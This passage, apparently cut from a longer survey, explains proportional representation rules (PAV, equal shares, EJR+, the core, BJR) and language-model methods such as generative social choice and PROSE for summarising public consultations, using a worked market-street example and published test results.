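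Removing a statement lowers the score by 1/j for each supporter who has j supported statements. If we add up these losses over all six statements, each participant contributes at most 1, so the total is at most 100. At least one statement can therefore be removed for a loss of no more than 100/6, or about 16.7. Swapping it for the new one gains at least 3.3 points, so the original slate can't have had the highest score. The argument relies on only one missing statement with 40 supporters, so it also proves EJR+, as Brill and Peters observed.

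Finding the best PAV slate is computationally hard when there are many statements, but one can start with any slate and swap statements until no swap helps much, which is fast and preserves the guarantee. Building the slate one statement at a time can break the guarantee. Aziz and colleagues describe an election with 1,199 voters and ten places in which this method leaves a united group of 120 voters with no representative, even though the group is just above the quota of 119.9.

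*Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) introduced the method of equal shares, in which participants buy statements together. In the example, each participant gets one coin and each statement costs 20 coins. Supporters of a statement split its price as equally as their remaining money allows, and the method buys the statement with the lowest individual share first. The 40 pedestrians buy the closure and the pavements, each paying half a coin per statement. The bus passengers then buy one statement for 0.87 of a coin each, and the traders buy theirs for 0.91. The disabled drivers have only 15 coins, five short of the price, so the fifth place stays empty until the organiser fills it by some other rule.

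Equal shares satisfies EJR+ because 40 people who want a missing statement can buy it for half a coin each. While they can, the method won't charge any of them more than half a coin for another statement. A member who has bought at most one statement therefore has at least half a coin left, and 40 such members could still afford the missing one.

### The core always exists

Becker and colleagues proved in 2026 that every set of votes has a slate in the core. Earlier that year, Dong and Peters (2026) had still described the question as open in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, who checked and rewrote the argument. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the result for the quota n/k.

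Their proof also uses imaginary money. Each participant divides one coin between the statements they support on the slate and a reserve. Four conditions must hold:

- Every participant's payments and reserve add up to one coin.
- Nobody pays more for any one statement than they keep in reserve.
- No statement on the slate receives more than the quota.
- The supporters of any missing statement hold less than the quota in reserve.

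If such payments exist, no group can have a valid objection. Suppose 40 people propose two statements that every one of them prefers to the slate. Each member pays their old amount for a supported statement that was already on the slate, and their whole reserve for a new one. For every supported statement a member loses, they gain a new one that costs them at least as much, and they also gain at least one extra new statement. Each member therefore pays at least one coin, and the group pays at least 40. But the group can pay at most 20 for each statement, and less than 20 for a new one, so the total must be below 40, which is a contradiction.

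The best PAV slate in the example passes this test. Each pedestrian pays a third of a coin for each of two statements and keeps a third, while everyone else pays half a coin and keeps half. No statement receives more than 13.3 coins, and the supporters of any omitted statement together have at most 11.5 coins left.

PAV doesn't always allow such payments, so Becker and colleagues designed a rule that looks for the slate whose valid payments are spread most evenly. Finding the best slate under this rule is computationally hard, but their swapping procedure quickly finds a slate in the core. That slate also satisfies a stronger condition, core+, which covers objections from fractions of people as well. Core+ implies EJR+, but the ordinary core does not. For example, if two participants both support statement a, and each also supports a different second statement, a slate with only the two second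 statements is in the core but fails EJR+.

The practical gain is small for short summaries. Becker and colleagues note that PAV was already known to reach the core for up to eight places if ties are broken correctly. The new result matters more for long slates, where organisers no longer have to wonder whether the strongest standard is achievable.

### How much the rules demand of real votes

A representation rule does little to protect minorities if almost any slate satisfies it. Brill and Peters generated artificial elections with 100 voters and 50 candidates, drew a committee of ten at random for each, and checked which rules it met. These committees often satisfied two older rules, proportional JR and EJR, but EJR+ was almost always much harder to satisfy. Dong and Peters write that in real elections, too, groups sharing several candidates are usually too small to qualify for protection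 under the older rules, so those rules often require little.

Dong and Peters also found a principled reason to prefer the newer versions. Suppose all 40 pedestrians support a statement missing from the slate, 39 of them support one statement on the slate, and none supports anything else on it. The slate satisfies EJR because the 40 have only the missing statement in common. If the last pedestrian also comes to support the statement on the slate, the group has two statements in common, but no member supports two on the slate. The slate now violates EJR, even though one person is better represented than before. It violates EJR+ in both cases. Dong and Peters show that any rule that avoids such reversals and meets a few other mild conditions must be at least as strict as PJR+, the corresponding version of proportional JR.

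Halpern and colleagues tested real votes from 13 Polis conversations, using slates of five, seven and ten statements. Their score divides the quota by the most PAV points that one extra statement could add. In the town example, adding all-day deliveries to the popular slate would gain 22 points, so the popular slate scores 20/22, or 0.91. The best PAV slate scores 20/11.5, or 1.74. A slate that scores above 1 is guaranteed to satisfy EJR, but one with a lower score may or may not satisfy it.

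The most popular statements scored below 1 in 38% of the tests, so in most cases counting votes was enough to produce a slate that met EJR. However, the researchers had filled in missing votes with predictions, which may have made participants look more alike than they were. The popular slate did worse on Reddit votes combined from a left-leaning and a conservative forum. About a quarter of voters there supported at most one of its ten comments, compared with under a tenth for a slate chosen with PAV. An organiser can't tell in advance which kind of conversation they have, and checking takes little effort.

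### When participants see only some statements

All these methods require data on which participants support which statements. In a Polis conversation about ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 statements but voted on an average of 10.57 each, about 5%. Knowing each statement's overall support does not make up for the missing votes. Suppose half the participants support only A, the other half support both B and C, and the slate has two places. Each statement has 50% support, but a slate of B and C contains nothing that the first half supports. Only votes from people who voted on at least two of the three statements can show how support for them overlaps.

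Halpern and colleagues proved that deciding in advance which statements to show together is impractical in the worst case. For some slate lengths, the number of different batches needed to guarantee justified representation (JR) grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the number of statements would multiply the number of batches by at least about 2,000.

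Their alternative adapts as votes come in. The software starts with any slate and shows each new participant that slate plus a few other statements. It uses the answers to estimate how many PAV points each outside statement would add, swaps in a promising one, and continues with new participants. This approach needs far fewer votes because it only has to estimate how the other statements compare with the current slate.

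An ordinary consultation still has too few participants for the formal guarantee. With 197 statements, five places, 20 votes per participant and a 95% chance of success, the formula requires about 4.3 billion participants. If the rule protects only groups of twice the usual size, this falls to around 13 million. These numbers are sufficient for the worst case, and real votes are less difficult. In the Polis tests, a more efficient version of the method had between 87 and 1,000 participants, each voting on 20 statements. It scored at least 1 in 83% of cases and never below 0.75.

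Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, asks how many randomly chosen people must vote on every statement to produce a slate that is fair to the whole population. The sample needed to guarantee EJR+ grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of places on the slate, and in some elections even JR requires a sample that grows with the third power. Doubling the number of places multiplies the required sample by about 8 to 16. The number of statements has much less effect on the sample size.

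Longer slates leave less room for error. With five places, there is always a slate that gives some representation to every united group larger than a sixth of the population, while JR requires this only for groups of at least a fifth, so estimates can be wrong by about three percentage points. With ten places, the margin is under one point. Kehne shows that if the threshold itself is lowered to n/(k+1), which removes the margin, no sample size is enough. The real ballots he examined needed fewer samples than the worst case.

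These guarantees apply to the population from which the sample is drawn at random. Most consultations are open to anyone who wants to reply, so even a perfect slate represents only the people who replied. If few disabled drivers hear about the vote, no rule for choosing statements can give them their proper share.

### Where statements differ from candidates

Unlike candidates in an election, two statements can mean the same thing. If "Ban cars from the street" were on the ballot beside "Close the street to cars", one idea could fill both of the pedestrians' places and the summary would still satisfy EJR. Duplicates can also split a group's support. If 11 traders see and approve one wording about deliveries, and the other 11 see and approve only another, neither statement has the 20 supporters that JR requires. Merging duplicates before the vote helps with both problems, as long as conditional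 views stay separate.

Statements can also contradict one another. A slate with "Close the street to cars" and "Keep the street open to cars" may describe a divided town well, but nobody could carry it out as a plan. Approval votes don't distinguish between participants who disagree with a statement, pass on it or never saw it, so a statement that 20 people support and 80 strongly oppose has as good a claim to a place as one that 20 support and nobody opposes.

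The most serious problem is that vague statements can satisfy these criteria. Suppose all 100 residents agree that "The town centre should work for everyone." A slate that includes that sentence satisfies JR whatever the other four statements are, because every resident agrees with at least one statement. Five such sentences would satisfy EJR+ and even the core, since every resident would agree with all five and no group could do better. The traders would then have no claim under any of these criteria, even if the slate never mentioned deliveries.

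Halpern and colleagues removed every comment that more than 60% of participants approved, because such comments made the fairness rules trivial to satisfy. An organiser could do the same, but a fixed cut-off would also remove some widely supported statements that are specific and useful. BJR instead assigns each statement only an equal share of the participants.

The quota also depends on the length of the slate, which the organiser chooses. The 12 people in the first market street example who wanted disabled parking would have no claim to a place on a slate of five. They would reach the quota only if the slate had nine places, which would lower the quota to 11.1. A view that one participant in 200 holds would need a slate of 200 statements. JR can protect a sizeable group from a majority, but an organiser who wants to hear about rare problems has to look for them separately.

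## A mention or a proportionate share: how much space a minority view is owed

Suppose nine people in a group of ten hold opinion X and the tenth holds the opposite. A summary gives each opinion one equally long sentence. Everyone can find their view in it, so it satisfies justified representation (JR), but someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that the group is evenly split. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, use this example to argue that the space a view gets should reflect how many people hold it.

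### Giving each statement its share of the participants

Under justified representation (JR), one popular statement can represent any number of people. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) cites earlier work in which one or two statements were typically enough to satisfy JR on a slate of eight, so JR did not constrain the other six or seven.

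Balanced justified representation (BJR) limits how many people a statement can represent. It comes from an earlier paper with the same main title as Boehmer and colleagues' work, *Generative Social Choice* by Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023). The rule uses utilities, which are numbers for how well a statement expresses a given participant's view. A slate of k statements for n participants satisfies BJR if an organiser can assign every participant to one statement so that:

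- each statement has n/k participants, rounded up or down, and
- there is no group of at least n/k participants who all give some statement a utility of θ or more, and all give their assigned statement less than θ.

The threshold θ can be any level. On a five-point scale with a quota of 20, for example, BJR fails if 20 people would all rate a missing statement 5 and their assigned statement 4 or lower. A stricter rule would reject a slate whenever every member of such a group preferred a missing statement to their assigned one, but Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can satisfy this rule.

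BJR also helps with vague statements. On a slate of five, "The town centre should work for everyone" can represent only 20 of 100 residents. Five such slogans would pass if residents could only agree or disagree, but they can fail when utilities measure how much residents like each statement. If 22 traders rate the slogans 2 out of 5 and "Allow deliveries all day" 5, the traders have a valid claim against the slate.

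However, BJR allows the misleading summary of the group of ten. With two statements, each must represent five people, so four holders of X are assigned to the opposing statement, and they can't object because they fall short of the quota of five. With ten statements, the rule works as intended, giving X nine statements and the opposite view one.

Boehmer and colleagues solve this by counting words instead of statements. If the summary can have B words, a statement of c words represents c × n/B participants, again rounded up or down, and a group needs c × n/B members, rounded up, to claim it. In a 100-word summary for ten people, a 10-word statement represents one person. One 10-word statement for each side would represent only two people, leaving eight holders of X without a statement. If both statements had 50 words, four holders of X would be assigned to the opposing one, and any of them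 could claim a 10-word statement of X instead. No one has such a claim when X gets 90 words and the opposite view gets 10.

BJR does not guarantee exact proportions. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people and four statements, so the quota is 1.5 people per statement. Three people agree on two statements, but a slate can satisfy BJR with only one statement for them, which two of the three support. The third is assigned to someone else's statement and can't object alone because one person is below the quota. Half the participants therefore get a quarter of the slate.

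### One consultation under rival standards

Suppose 100 people reply to a plan to close a market street to cars. Ninety support it because they want cleaner air. Eight oppose it because shops would lose trade. Two point out that fire engines have no other route to the flats behind the market. The table shows how much of a 100-word summary each group would get under different standards, assuming that people support every statement written for their own group and no others.

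| Standard | 90 supporters | 8 opponents | 2 on fire access |
|---|---|---|---|
| JR, five 20-word statements | At least 20 words | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| BJR, five 20-word statements | At least 80 words | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Length-based BJR | About 90 words | About 8 words | About 2 words |
| Shares that match the submissions | 90 words | 8 words | 2 words |
| Equal space | 33 words | 33 words | 33 words |
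| Equal coverage | One sentence is enough | One sentence is enough | One sentence is enough |
| A mention for every position | At least a sentence | At least a sentence | At least a sentence |
| Quality of argument | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Probably the most |

Eight words are enough to state an objection such as "Closing the street would cost shops their trade." A two-word mention like "Fire access" would tell an official very little about the problem.

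*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) measured both equal and proportional space in news summaries by 13 models. For its "Equal Fairness" score, a classifier labels each sentence of a summary as left, centre or right, and the score is the gap between the largest and smallest shares. "Ratio Fairness" uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the summary's mix of views with that of the source articles. That distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times how far it moves.

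If all three views on the street count as equally far apart, a summary with equal thirds has a gap of 0 but a distance of 0.57 from the submissions. A summary split 90/8/2 has a distance of 0 but a gap of 0.88. No summary of this consultation could score well on both measures, and Huang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in the models' results.

Ratio Fairness also protects very small groups only weakly. A summary with nine sentences for the supporters, one for the opponents and none about fire access would have a distance of only 0.02. And the researchers used the classifier's confidence to estimate the summary's shares, although being 90% sure that a text leans left is different from finding that 90% of its content does.

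Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, measure something other than space. A model estimates the probability that a submission supports a given summary sentence. Averaging this over all the sentences and all the submissions from one group gives that group's coverage, P_g, and averaging over everyone's submissions gives P. With K groups, the score is:

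Equal Coverage = (1/K) × the sum of |P − P_g| over the groups

A score of 0 means the summary is perfectly fair. If the street summary has one sentence for each of the three views, every submission supports one sentence in three. Each group's coverage is then 1/3 and the score is 0, whatever the groups' sizes.

A summary with nine sentences for the supporters and one for the opponents could score well or badly, depending on what the supporters wrote. If all 90 supporters make the same nine points, the score is 0.54. If each supporter makes only one of the nine points, with ten people making each point, the score is about 0.03. Under this standard, a majority earns more space only if it has more to say, however large it is.

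Li and colleagues make this case with a set of reviews in which two thirds are positive and mostly discuss two topics, while the negative third is spread evenly over four. A summary that matched those shares would have to repeat a positive topic while leaving out negative ones. They also asked people to judge 25 summaries on which Equal Coverage and a measure of matching shares disagreed, and people agreed with Equal Coverage on 17. This support is modest, and it comes from product reviews, which shoppers read mainly to learn what might be wrong with a product. An official reading a summary of public opinion may also want to know how many people object to a plan.

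A guaranteed mention is less simple than it sounds, because someone has to decide which positions are distinct. Hafid and colleagues propose a "coverage gap" that could help. For each opinion left off the slate, they find the closest opinion on it, measuring distance as the share of participants who voted differently on the two. The gap is the largest of these distances. They intend it to expose cases where BJR leaves out a novel but unpopular opinion, which they point out can happen.

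It would not do so here. If the slate has statements from the supporters and the opponents, the missing statement about fire access is only 0.10 away from the opponents' statement, because 90 people voted against both. The two statements have nothing else in common.

Selecting by quality of argument would probably put fire access first, because it could make the plan unworkable. This responds to Lazar and Manuali's worry that AI summaries may capture frequent but uninformative points and miss one or two brilliant ideas, or a few people's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. But somebody has to judge quality, and officials who already favour the closure could dismiss the shopkeepers' argument as poor. Counting supporters gives them less room to do that.

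### Four premises behind proportional space

The argument for proportional space rests on the claim that readers take the length of a passage as a sign of how common the view is. Boehmer and colleagues support this claim with their example of ten people but did not test it on readers. It seems plausible, but the summary could state the numbers instead. "Nine people hold X and one disagrees" would not mislead anyone, even if both views then got equal space. Li and colleagues also note that words such as "most" and "a few" can show how common a view is in little space.

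This solution depends on accurate counts. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to count the opinions on each side before summarising them. They drew on psychological research showing that people reason better about "how many out of 100" than about abstract probabilities. Adding the instruction to a plain prompt reduced one measure of unfairness from 30.8 to 27.3 for GPT-4o mini, but raised it from 28.0 to 33.9 for a small Llama model. These models are old, and newer ones may count better. Counting in a separate step that a person can check would still be safer.

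Counting support is harder when participants haven't voted on one another's submissions. In *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026), researchers used embeddings to infer who would approve of each of 75 comments from Bowling Green, Kentucky, then checked a ten-statement summary for disproportionate representation. The inferred votes depend on the embedding model and on how similar two texts must be to count as agreement, so a summary that included such numbers would need to call them estimates.

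Proportional space also assumes that the people who replied resemble the public. Fish and colleagues tested their method on a representative sample of 100 US residents, so the proportions in their slate are some evidence of national opinion. In an open consultation, people choose whether to take part. If the town as a whole is split 60 to 40 on the street closure, a summary that gives supporters 90% of the space may reflect the replies accurately, but it reflects the town less accurately than an even split would.

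Another premise is that each submission is a separate contribution. Suppose 60 of the 90 supporters sent in the same text from a cycling club. Counting that text once leaves 31 supporting submissions, eight opposing ones and two about fire access, which raises the opponents' share from 8% to about 20%. The 60 are real people who may have had no time to write their own text, so it would be wrong to ignore them. But they all made the same argument, so the summary can report all 60 in its figures without giving that argument 60 times the space.

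The last premise is that more common views deserve more of an official's attention. This would be right if a consultation were a vote, where each person has an equal say and 90 people outweigh two. But a consultation also gathers information for the official, and two residents who know the fire engines' route may contribute more than 90 who repeat that they want clean air. Lazar and Manuali count this kind of collective intelligence, along with equality, among the main values of democracy.

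Numbers still matter in a consultation. Lazar and Manuali point out that a summary usually strengthens one side, and that the other side will have a reason to reject it if its accuracy is in doubt. An official who announces that "the public supports the closure" is using the consultation as a poll, and should have to show the true proportions.

Proportional space therefore makes the most sense for a slate that draws on a representative sample and shows no figures. For most open consultations, it would be better to print the number of participants beside each view and give each view enough words to be understood.

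### Groups below the quota

On a slate of five, the quota is 20 people, so BJR guarantees nothing to the eight opponents or the two people who raised fire access. Five statements in favour of the closure would satisfy the rule, even though these ten participants would each be assigned to a statement they reject. If the council then published the slate with the note "each statement represents 20 people", everyone would appear to support the plan. The council should instead publish how many of the people assigned to each statement agree with it.

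Methods from summarisation research can have cut-offs too. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes a method for training models to produce fairer summaries. The method identifies the most over- and under-represented groups in a set of documents, but it considers only groups that account for more than 10% of the documents, so it would exclude both small groups here.

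A longer slate lowers the quota. This table shows the minimum each group gets under BJR, assuming 20 words per statement and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Statements | Quota | For the supporters | For the opponents | On fire access | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 24 seconds |
| 13 | 7.7 | 11 | 1 | 0 | About 1 minute |
| 50 | 2 | 45 | 4 | 1 | 4 minutes |

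Four minutes is a short time for an official to spend reading, but 45 of the 50 statements would support the closure, and most would repeat one another. In Hafid and colleagues' tests, repetition rose quickly with slate length on questions where participants largely agreed, regardless of the selection method. An official who starts skimming repeated statements about clean air may well skim the one about fire engines too.

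Shorter statements help more than a longer slate. Boehmer and colleagues compared slates of exactly five statements, each of any length, with slates that had a word limit but no fixed number of statements. The five-statement slates were two to three times as long, yet they typically left some participants with a statement that fitted their view very poorly, as scored by a language model.

With a word limit, whether a group's quota is large enough also depends on how briefly someone can state its view. "Fire engines have no other route to the market flats" has ten words, so it fits the quota of two people out of 100 once the summary reaches 500 words, or two minutes' reading. If the same two people were among 10,000 participants, the summary would need 50,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read. In a consultation of that size, the council would need a separate list of rare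 points that could change the decision, chosen for their content rather than their level of support.

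## Writing new statements with a guarantee of representation

A method that selects from participants' own statements can't help a group if nobody has written a statement its members could agree on. A language model can write that statement. Fish and colleagues developed a process called generative social choice, in which a model writes the statements and a voting procedure decides whom each one represents. They proved that the resulting slate satisfies BJR against every statement anyone could write, if the model answers two kinds of query perfectly. Real models make mistakes, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate their answers are.

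### Two queries and a greedy process

The rating query, formally called a discriminative query, predicts how a given participant would rate a given statement. The model bases its prediction on what the participant has written, so it can predict ratings of statements the participant has never seen.

The writing query, or generative query, takes a set of participants and a number r. It returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among those participants is as high as possible. With r = 20, for example, it maximizes the rating given by the statement's 20th most supportive participant. If r is the size of the whole set, the result is a lowest common denominator, written for the least satisfied person. If r is 1, the result may delight only one participant.

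To make a slate of k statements for n participants, the process sets r to the quota, n/k, and adds the statement that the writing query returns. It assigns that statement to the n/k participants predicted to rate it highest, removes them, and repeats with the remaining participants. This resembles greedy approval voting, but it uses ratings instead of approvals and has an unlimited supply of statements.

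Suppose six people need two statements about the market street, so the quota is three. The writing query could return any sentence, but four sentences are enough to show the steps. Ratings run from 0 to 6.

| | "Close the street to all traffic" | "Keep the street open" | "Admit only deliveries and disabled drivers" | "Make the town centre better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
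| Cara | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Elif | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Finn | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

In round one, the four statements' third-highest ratings are 5, 2, 4 and 3, so the process picks the full closure and assigns Ana, Ben and Cara to it. In round two, only three people remain, so each statement's third-highest rating is also its lowest. These ratings are 0, 2, 4 and 3, so the process picks the statement about deliveries and disabled drivers, which Dev rates 5 and Elif and Finn rate 4.

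Perhaps nobody submitted that statement. Elif and Finn may have written only that shops need deliveries, and Dev only that his mother must be able to park. If the process could choose only from the other three statements, the best one for them would be the slogan about a better town centre.

To see why the slate must satisfy BJR, suppose three people would all rate some missing statement θ or higher. All three are still present at the start of the first round in which the process sets any of them aside, so the missing statement is available in that round, with a third-highest rating of at least θ. The writing query returns a statement whose third-highest rating is at least as high, so the three people assigned to it all rate it θ or higher. At least one of them belongs to the original group and therefore has no complaint at that threshold, which is all BJR requires. The same argument works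 for any number of participants and statements.

More than one slate can satisfy BJR. A slate with "Close the street to all traffic" and "Keep the street open" would also satisfy it. Elif and Finn would prefer that slate, but Dev would end up with a statement he rates 2.

### When the model can read only some participants

This proof assumes that the writing query takes into account everyone still in the process. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and Fish and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail under this limit.

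With 100 participants and a slate of five statements, no process can guarantee even JR if each writing query covers at most 16 people, however many queries it makes. Suppose all 100 people support one popular statement, and every possible group of 16 also has a statement that only its members support. When asked to write for any 16 people, the model can return that group's own statement, which is as good for them as the popular one. Five such statements satisfy at most 80 people. At least 20 people then support nothing on the slate, although they all support the popular statement, and this violates JR.

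Queries that cover 20 people would restore the guarantee in principle, because the process could try every group of 20, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups. Even with larger queries of 1,250 people each, the worst case for ten statements and 10,000 participants takes more than 10³⁵ queries.

These worst cases arise only in an unusual population, where almost any group of people has a statement that appeals to them and to nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. If people's views on a topic run from left to right, and they like statements close to their own position, any statement that pleases two people will also please everyone between them.

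The VC dimension, a measure from the theory of machine learning, makes this precise. Say that a statement picks out the people who rate it at or above some threshold. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people from which statements can pick out every possible subset. In the left-to-right example it is 2, because with any three people, no statement can pick out the outer two without the one in the middle. If opinions vary along three dimensions, such as economic, social and religious views, it is 4.

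When the VC dimension d is finite, random sampling restores the guarantee. In each round, the process draws a sample, writes a statement for the members of the sample who are not yet represented, and predicts everyone's rating to decide whom the statement represents. The required sample size grows in proportion to k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the acceptable risk of failure, but doesn't depend on the number of participants.

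This solution only helps very large consultations. With three-dimensional opinions, five statements and a 5% risk, the formula in the proof gives about 86,000 people, multiplied by a constant that the proof does not specify. A consultation with 100 participants would not benefit, but its submissions may well fit into a single query anyway.

### How well GPT-4o predicted ratings

Fish and colleagues tested the queries on abortion policy with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They asked 100 US residents four open questions and had each write a three-sentence statement of their position. The participants also rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well each captured their view, and explained their ratings. The model then predicted each rating from the participant's other answers, including their ratings of the other four statements.

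Over the 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 of a point. The process depends more on the order of the ratings than on their exact values, so the researchers also checked pairs of predictions. When the true ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For pairs in which two people rated the same statement, it was correct 83.3% of the time. This comparison determines which people are assigned to which statements, and the result shows that the model was doing more than recognising popular statements.

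The model had a lot of information about each participant. Participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each, and the median participant spent 26 minutes writing. Predictions would probably be worse in an ordinary consultation, where many people write two sentences and rate nothing.

Writing statements was harder for GPT-4o than rating them. It could write a good statement for people who broadly agreed, but it struggled to identify those people. The method therefore used clustering to find like-minded groups, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. In a test on random groups of four, each statement was scored by the rating of its least satisfied member, using ratings predicted by the rating query rather than given by the members. A generated statement beat all four members' own statements 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected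 if it were no better than theirs.

The prompt for this step tells the model to leave out any point on which the group fundamentally disagrees, unless it can find wording that everyone would accept. This is sensible for pleasing the least satisfied member, but it could also remove one person's condition, such as Dev's parking for his mother, from a statement that is supposed to represent him.

### Eighty-four out of 100

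In the full pilot, the process produced five statements from the first 100 participants' answers. A new sample of 100 US residents, balanced by gender and 2020 vote, then rated them. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Fifty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally", 30 said "excellently", and only one chose a level below "well".

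Matching people to statements after they have rated them makes this result easier to reach. If each of five statements suited a random 30% of people, about 83% would find at least one that suited them. The real boost was probably smaller, because ratings in the pilot weren't random and the limit of 20 people per statement makes a high score harder to reach. Still, the ten statements that the fresh sample rated averaged only 2.74, compared with 5.31 for assigned statements.

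The other five of those ten statements are a better comparison. GPT-4o wrote them in response to a single request, after reading all the answers, without any voting procedure. With the same matching, 78 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, and three chose a level below "well". Most of the 84 therefore seems to come from having five competent statements on a topic with a few familiar positions. The difference of six people may be a real improvement, but with a sample of 100 it may also be chance.

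Matching people to the statement that suits them best is a reasonable way to learn whether any statement on the slate represents them. It is a weaker test of whether the process correctly identified whom each statement represents. Testing that would require assigning people to statements using only what they had written, then asking for their ratings.

On the slate with guaranteed representation, three of the five statements make nearly the same case for legal abortion as a private decision. One opposes abortion in most cases, and one supports legal abortion in cases of danger, rape or incest, with better education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. This is roughly proportional, since about 60 of the first 100 participants preferred one of the two example statements in favour of broad legal access. About eight preferred an example that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted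 it afterwards. That group is well below the quota of 20, and no statement on the slate clearly expresses its view.

The slate from the single request did include a statement about time limits and another calling for a total ban. An official would learn more about the range of opinion from that slate and more about the balance of opinion from the one with the guarantee.

Fish and colleagues also checked each slate for complaints by comparing it with the statements on the other. Five people rated the total ban "exceptionally" but gave a lower rating to the statement they were assigned on the guaranteed slate. The largest such group for the single-request slate had nine people. Both groups were smaller than the 20 people needed to show a violation of BJR, but checking each slate against only five alternative statements can't prove that BJR holds.

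### Word limits and imperfect answers

The 2025 extension by Boehmer and colleagues limits the total number of words in the slate. The process starts at the top of the rating scale and, for each permitted length, requests the statement that the most remaining participants would rate at that level. If a statement has enough supporters for its length, the process adds it to the slate and sets aside as many of those supporters as the length requires. If no statement of any permitted length has enough supporters, the process moves down to the next rating level.

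The extension also allows the queries to be wrong, and measures the errors with four numbers:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- γ is the number of supporters that the writing query finds, as a share of the most it could have found.
- δ is how far those supporters' ratings may fall short of the level requested.
- μ allows for the model's habit of writing less than the permitted length. At 0.8, the query is only sure to match statements up to 80% of that length.

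Boehmer and colleagues proved that if a group is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual required size, no missing statement can improve on the assigned ones by more than 2β + δ for every member. Suppose β and δ are each one point, and γ and μ are each 0.8. A group that would normally need 20 members to be sure of protection now needs 32, and the guarantee only rules out a missing statement from which everyone in the group would gain more than three points.

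The rating error counts twice because the model can rate the statement a group wants too low by β and also rate the statement the group gets too high by β. No process that relies on such ratings can guarantee a smaller gap.

The guarantee depends on β, which is the largest prediction error, not the average. On a scale from 1 to 6, a β of 2.5 makes 2β equal to the full width of the scale, so the guarantee rules out nothing. A single rating mispredicted by that much is enough to cause this, even if every other prediction is perfect. One such mistake would rarely do much harm in practice, but an average error of 0.93 isn't enough to establish a guarantee of this kind.

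In simulations with 60 artificial participants, random errors did much less damage than the theory allows, but they still often broke the exact rule. The most careful version of the process never left a group with a valid complaint when there were no errors, but it did in 45 of 100 runs when ratings were off by up to one point on a scale 20 points wide and the writing query had modest errors.

### PROSE on drug reviews and a Polis conversation

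PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) implements this process with GPT-4o and needs only some text from each participant. Boehmer and colleagues ran it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, two about a contraceptive pill and one about a weight-loss drug, and on comments by 41 people in a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates had 160 words for each set of reviews (two per reviewer) and 164 for Bowling Green (four per resident).

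They compared PROSE with four simpler methods:

- One request to GPT-4o to write a proportional slate from the participants' texts.
- The same request without the texts, so that the model had to guess what people think.
- Clustering the texts and writing one statement per cluster, with length in proportion to the cluster's size.
- A version of PROSE with five statements of any length.

A separate GPT-4o prompt scored how well each participant's assigned statement captured their view, from 1 to 6. The researchers also tested 100 alternative statements from each run to see how many gave some group a valid complaint under BJR.

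| Texts | Average score: PROSE | Average score: best alternative | Valid complaints: PROSE | Valid complaints: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Contraceptive pill, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Weight-loss drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE came first on both measures every time. On the weight-loss drug, its lead in average score over two of the alternatives, including the request with no reviews, was small enough to be chance. No PROSE slate fully satisfied BJR under these scores, since at least 5% of the alternatives gave some group a valid complaint.

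The scoring is a bigger worry than the margins, because no participant rated any of these slates. To check the scoring prompt, Boehmer and colleagues used it to predict how 51 Bowling Green participants would view other people's comments, based on the comments each had written, and compared the predictions with their actual votes. For 43 of them (84%), the comments they supported scored higher on average than the ones they opposed. The rating query inside PROSE also succeeded for 43. Each therefore got the direction wrong for eight people, even though this task is much easier than telling a good summary of someone's view from an adequate one.

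Both prompts failed for the same four people. If the failures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about one person, and an overlap of four or more would occur only about 1.5% of the time. Some participants therefore seem hard for GPT-4o to predict, however the request is worded. Boehmer and colleagues don't describe these four people, who may have held unusual views or written very little.

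PROSE assigned participants to statements using its own predictions. If the researchers had instead matched people afterwards, using the scores from the evaluation, its average score would typically have risen by around 15%. That gives a rough idea of how much the matching in the abortion pilot could have raised the average score there.

The slates are also repetitive. One slate about the contraceptive pill has 14 statements, most of which either praise the pill or condemn its side effects in slightly different words. The last is just "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues trace the repetition to the order of the steps. A long statement for a whole group narrowly misses the highest rating level, and then a shorter one that part of the group rates highly enough joins the slate. By the time the process lowers the required rating, too few people remain to claim the long statement, and the cycle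 repeats.

### People whose ratings are hard to predict

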